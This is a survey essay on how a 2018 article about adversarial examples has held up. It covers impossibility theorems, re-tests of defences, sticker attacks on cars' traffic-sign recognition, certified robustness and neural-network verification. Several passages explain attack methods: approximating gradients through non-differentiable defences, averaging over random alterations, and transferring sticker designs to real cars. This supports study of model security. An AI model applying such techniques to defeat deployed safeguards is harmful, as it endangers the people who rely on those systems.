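A verifier can confirm that a model is robust only if a robust model exists. The article approaches the question of whether one exists through the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem states that all classification algorithms have the same average accuracy on new inputs across all possible datasets. Suppose a model must classify two new signs, each of which could be "stop" or "yield". Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four possible cases, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so on average it gets half of them right. An algorithm can do better only by exploiting a pattern in the world.

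Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot ask whether Wolpert's theorem also applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. Their explanation of the difficulty is garbled in the printed article but intact in the June post. Wolpert's average includes datasets in which a tiny change to an image changes its true class. Research on adversarial examples assumes that tiny changes never do this, so the theorem does not directly apply. If a similar theorem holds, attackers might have a permanent advantage because of "inherent statistical difficulties" in predicting new inputs. Otherwise, defenders might have the advantage on many problems.

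The article presents the question as open. It leaves out a theorem that Papernot and McDaniel had proved with two colleagues in 2016, although it cites their paper for other points. In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot had described the result as "a first no free lunch theorem for adversarial examples". The theorem assumes an attack so effective that even the best model of a given type incurs an extra loss of α. If an attacker is present with probability q, every model of that type then has an average loss at least qα above the best possible loss without attackers. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and the theorem does not establish when such attacks exist. A richer type of model can reduce the loss, but it usually needs more data.

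By May 2018, Tsipras and colleagues had a more specific result about an artificial problem. In this problem, one feature indicates the correct class 70% of the time, and many others each carry almost no information but are very informative together. They proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on it has a robust accuracy of at most 2.3% against a suitable ℓ∞ attack, as Dohmatob recounts in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (2018).

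Dohmatob's own theorem, posted three months after the CACM article, covers many more distributions. It assumes that the model misclassifies some share of a class, say stop signs, without any attack, and that the distribution of that class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. This condition holds, for example, for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere. Where it holds in high dimensions, almost all inputs in the class lie close to any set that is not extremely improbable. The model's mistakes form such a set, so a small change to most stop signs is enough to make the model misclassify them.

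If σ measures the natural variation within the class and an image has p pixels, the theorem starts to limit robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation of

ε = σ × √(2 ln(1/e) / p)

With an error rate of 1% and 10,000 pixels, the threshold is about 0.03σ. At twice that threshold, robust accuracy is at most 1%. Lowering the error rate to one in a million raises the threshold only to about 0.05σ.

How threatening this is depends on σ, which for Gaussian data is the spread in the most variable direction, not the spread of a single pixel. If photographs differed mainly in overall brightness, with all pixels varying together by about 0.2, σ would be 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. The threshold would then be about 0.6, an obvious change. Dohmatob also tested a network on MNIST and found that its accuracy fell slowly and then suddenly as ε grew, as the theorem predicts. But the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023)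 points out that MNIST might not satisfy the inequality, so this result is only weak support for the theorem.

Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region well away from the others. The classifier assigns each region, with a margin around it, to its class. This does not contradict Dohmatob, whose bound limits robustness only when a class is sufficiently spread out. The proof does not provide a way to find this classifier.

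Measurements suggest that standard image collections have the necessary gaps. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest pairs of images from different classes in four collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even the closest such pair of training images differed by 0.212 in some pixel, while attacks in experiments usually change pixels by at most 0.031. After the researchers set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images, all four collections had gaps of more than twice the usual attack size. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these images. For other images, this conclusion depends on the assumption that the gaps persist.

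Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same pictures at different resolutions. As resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space of possible images, which undermines the assumptions of most impossibility theorems. Attacks still became easier, even on models with extra protection. The theorems may therefore correctly predict that attacks get easier as resolution increases but give the wrong reason for it. The cause may include how networks use the data, as well as the data itself.

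Two papers from 2026 most directly address the article's concern about "inherent statistical difficulties", by studying how many examples a learner needs. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Earlier work had found that robust learning does need more examples for particular distributions. Their method trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The proof assumes that the learner has been given the set of perturbations the attacker may use, but the article says defenders cannot fully anticipate these. The proof also guarantees only a result close to that of the best classifier of a chosen type, and even that classifier may perform poorly under attack.

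Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently reached the same result for cases where some classifier of the chosen type is perfectly robust. Montasser also found that, for some types of classifier, a learner that relies on robust training as its basic tool must run it at least 2^(d+1) − 1 times, however many examples it has. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how rich a type of classifier is by the largest number of inputs that such classifiers can label in every possible way. When d is 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 training runs.

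## How its claims have held up, 2018 to 2026

### Few strong defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) appeared five months before the CACM article and gave good evidence that few defences were strong. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. The inventors had reported, but not proved, that these defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the inventors had chosen.

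Some of the seven defences passed each image through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues ran the step normally but computed the gradient as if the step did nothing. This approximate gradient was accurate enough to guide an attack over many small steps. Other defences altered each image at random, which made the gradient different every time, so Athalye and colleagues averaged it over many random alterations. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%, measured without the adversarial training that some inventors had added.

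The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every pixel could change by up to 0.031. So the CACM article was right that strong defences were scarce.

Adversarial training has improved a good deal since 2018. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows how the best score has risen for CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031.

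| Year of publication | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The undefended model on the same list has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Using it as the baseline understates how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, putting the loss at only about one percentage point. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports an ordinary accuracy of 99.44% for a leading undefended CIFAR-10 model, and also finds a substantial loss when it compares robust and ordinary models of the same architecture.

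Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the 2024 record by training on 300 million synthetic images. They also trained many models of different sizes to predict how robust accuracy grows with computing power, and they expect it to level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

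Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small test with volunteers that people would label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fit, which a limit on the norm does not prevent. Some failures on RobustBench are therefore faults in the test, but the gap between 74% and 90% is a real weakness of the models.

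The article claims that L-BFGS, given enough time, almost always fools defended models. This is true if the perturbation can be any size. L-BFGS looks for the smallest perturbation that works, but that perturbation may still be large. Athalye and colleagues point out that any classifier should fail every time if the attacker can change the image without limit, and they treat an unlimited attack that sometimes fails as faulty. Success without a limit therefore reveals nothing about the defence. The claim is false of the best current defences when perturbations are limited to 8/255, since the known attacks then fool the best model on only about 21% of the images that it otherwise classifies correctly.

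### Small perturbations and real road signs

In the same month as the CACM article, Goodfellow and four others published *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018), which undermines the article's main example. It examined the assumption, made in well over fifty papers on defences, that the attacker receives a randomly chosen legitimate input and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling case. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to evade copyright filters because their audience doesn't mind, and spammers design their images from scratch.

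Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary road signs less well. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Designers must plan for missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind.

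The criticism applies only partly to the CACM article. The article requires that a person can still recognise the sign, which allows stickers and scratches, although its photographs and formulas concern small changes. Small perturbations are also worth studying, partly because a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and be easier to deny, as Gilmer and colleagues concede. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a model that fails against small perturbations is not secure against a less restricted attacker. Such perturbations are a sensible minimum test of a defence, even if few real attackers would use only those.

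Researchers have since tried altered signs on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, without access to its internals. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test. They tried three published attacks, which use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign, on four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands in the United States. For each attack, they designed the stickers using two publicly available machine learning models and relied on transferability to fool the cars.

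Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each combination on three drives at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure in bright sun. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Only two of the 30 combinations hid the sign, and both did so on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs.

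With only three drives, an attack that succeeds every time could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails every time could have a true rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, but they tested only four models, each from a different brand.

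Part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign for as little as one second, removed it, and waited for up to a minute. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there until they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there were ten such moments and the attack had an independent 90% chance of working at each, it would succeed only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack would succeed 65% of the time.

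Some white-box attacks had reported success rates of about 50% to 90%, but these fell to 6.6% or less when Wang and colleagues took memory into account. Memory does not explain which car the stickers fooled, because that car remembers stop signs, while the other car that recognises them does not remember them and resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' classifiers must matter too. The experiments show that an outsider can make some cars miss a stop sign, but the stickers were conspicuous, unlike the faint perturbation in the CACM article's photographs.

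### What verifiers can now prove

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot hoped that verification would end the arms race between attackers and defenders. In 2018, exact verifiers such as Reluplex could handle only small networks, because they had to analyse individual units. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues presented in 2019, avoids this. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. If the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies as "stop", a slight change to the photograph cannot make "yield" the most common answer, because adding noise to the changed photograph produces nearly the same collection of images.

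The guarantee uses the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a share p of more than half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the limit is about 1.16. In practice, a program can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

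In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) obtain guarantees that hold with certainty for large networks. They build each layer so that the distance between two inputs never grows as they pass through it. Suppose such a network outputs a single score, positive for "stop" and negative for "yield". If the score for a photograph is 0.8, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.8 can change the answer. Most earlier systems of this kind had 32 million parameters or fewer, but Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion.

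The perturbations are still small. Hu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind on ImageNet, for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 1. An ImageNet photograph typically has about 150,000 input values, so a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, would change each value by about 0.26% of the range from black to white.

Verifiers for ordinary networks have also advanced. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 programs on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates lower and upper bounds on what each layer can output over the neighbourhood of an input. If these bounds are too loose to give an answer, it divides the problem into cases and tries again. The competition includes 186 problems on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex was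 built to check. Some of these originally took days, and some never finished. Three programs now solve all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as a collision-avoidance network. The winner proved all 18 properties tested on that network, some of which allow changes to only one pixel while others allow changes to every pixel. The result shows that verifiers can process a large network, but it does not show how much protection they can prove, because Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes.

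The competition's image classifiers, which their developers trained to be easy to verify, give clearer results. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no perturbation within the limit changes the answer. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
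|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

At the 8/255 limit, the model with proof of robustness misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary images, compared with about 6% for the best model without proof, which withstands the known attacks on 73.71% of images. Certified accuracy at this limit has improved slowly since 2020, when a model listed on RobustBench reached 32.24%. Giving the verifier more computing time would help only a little, because it ran out of time on just 1.34% of the images for the model in the table.

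Verification works best when a system has few inputs. One set of problems in the competition concerns controllers whose situation can be described completely with two to six numbers. The verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds in every situation within stated bounds, not only near chosen examples. Three programs solved all 12 of these problems, proving six controllers safe and finding a failure in the other six. For such systems, verification already provides what Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot called for.

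Proving robustness is much harder for road signs. The competition has 45 problems with photographs of German traffic signs, and no program proved robustness in any of them. The winner found adversarial examples for 36. The networks in these problems restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, so other sign classifiers may do better.

The verifiers also make mistakes. On the main problems, the winner gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the fourth-placed program gave 94. An incorrect answer could be a false proof or an adversarial example that doesn't work. A false proof is particularly dangerous because it gives developers a reason to stop looking for failures. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require programs to output proofs that others can check.

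### Whether the arms race continues

The CACM article left open whether attackers have a permanent advantage. On CIFAR-10, defenders have made lasting progress. The adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack in the 2018 re-test and still has 44.04% on RobustBench, after years of better attacks. But new defences still lose some of their reported strength. In 2024, researchers added a component to the record-holding model and scored 75.28% against AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the new component reduced this to 73.10%, below the original model's score. A 2021 defence dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% against adversarial examples made for the model it was built on.

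These losses are much smaller than the collapses of 2018, but both happened because the first tests used attacks that were too weak.

Language models make the defender's task harder because they accept text of almost any content and length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^47 sequences of ten fragments. The verifier can avoid trying them all only if the permitted inputs follow a pattern that it can analyze as a whole.

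Existing proofs therefore cover small parts of language systems. The verification competition includes two small classifiers that judge sentences after another model has turned them into lists of 30 numbers. One recognises users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. For each problem, the verifier checks a range of numbers that contains several rewordings of one sentence. The two best programs settled all 1,080 problems. They proved 418 ranges safe and found errors in the other 662, although the developers had used adversarial training. Some of these errors may be harmless in practice, because not every list of numbers in a range corresponds to a real sentence. The proofs also don't cover the model that produces the numbers.

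*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves in each of the first two layers of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, when the input varies slightly. Attention determines which earlier words the model uses. Certifying it in one layer does not guarantee what text the model will produce.

Bartoldson and colleagues see the slow progress on CIFAR-10 as a warning. They argue that if nobody can fully protect a model that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, protecting large general-purpose models may be impractical or even impossible. This does not strictly follow, since a developer can limit what a language model is able to do as well as try to make its answers robust. Such limits would reduce the damage from a successful attack, but they would not give the assurance that Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot wanted from verification.
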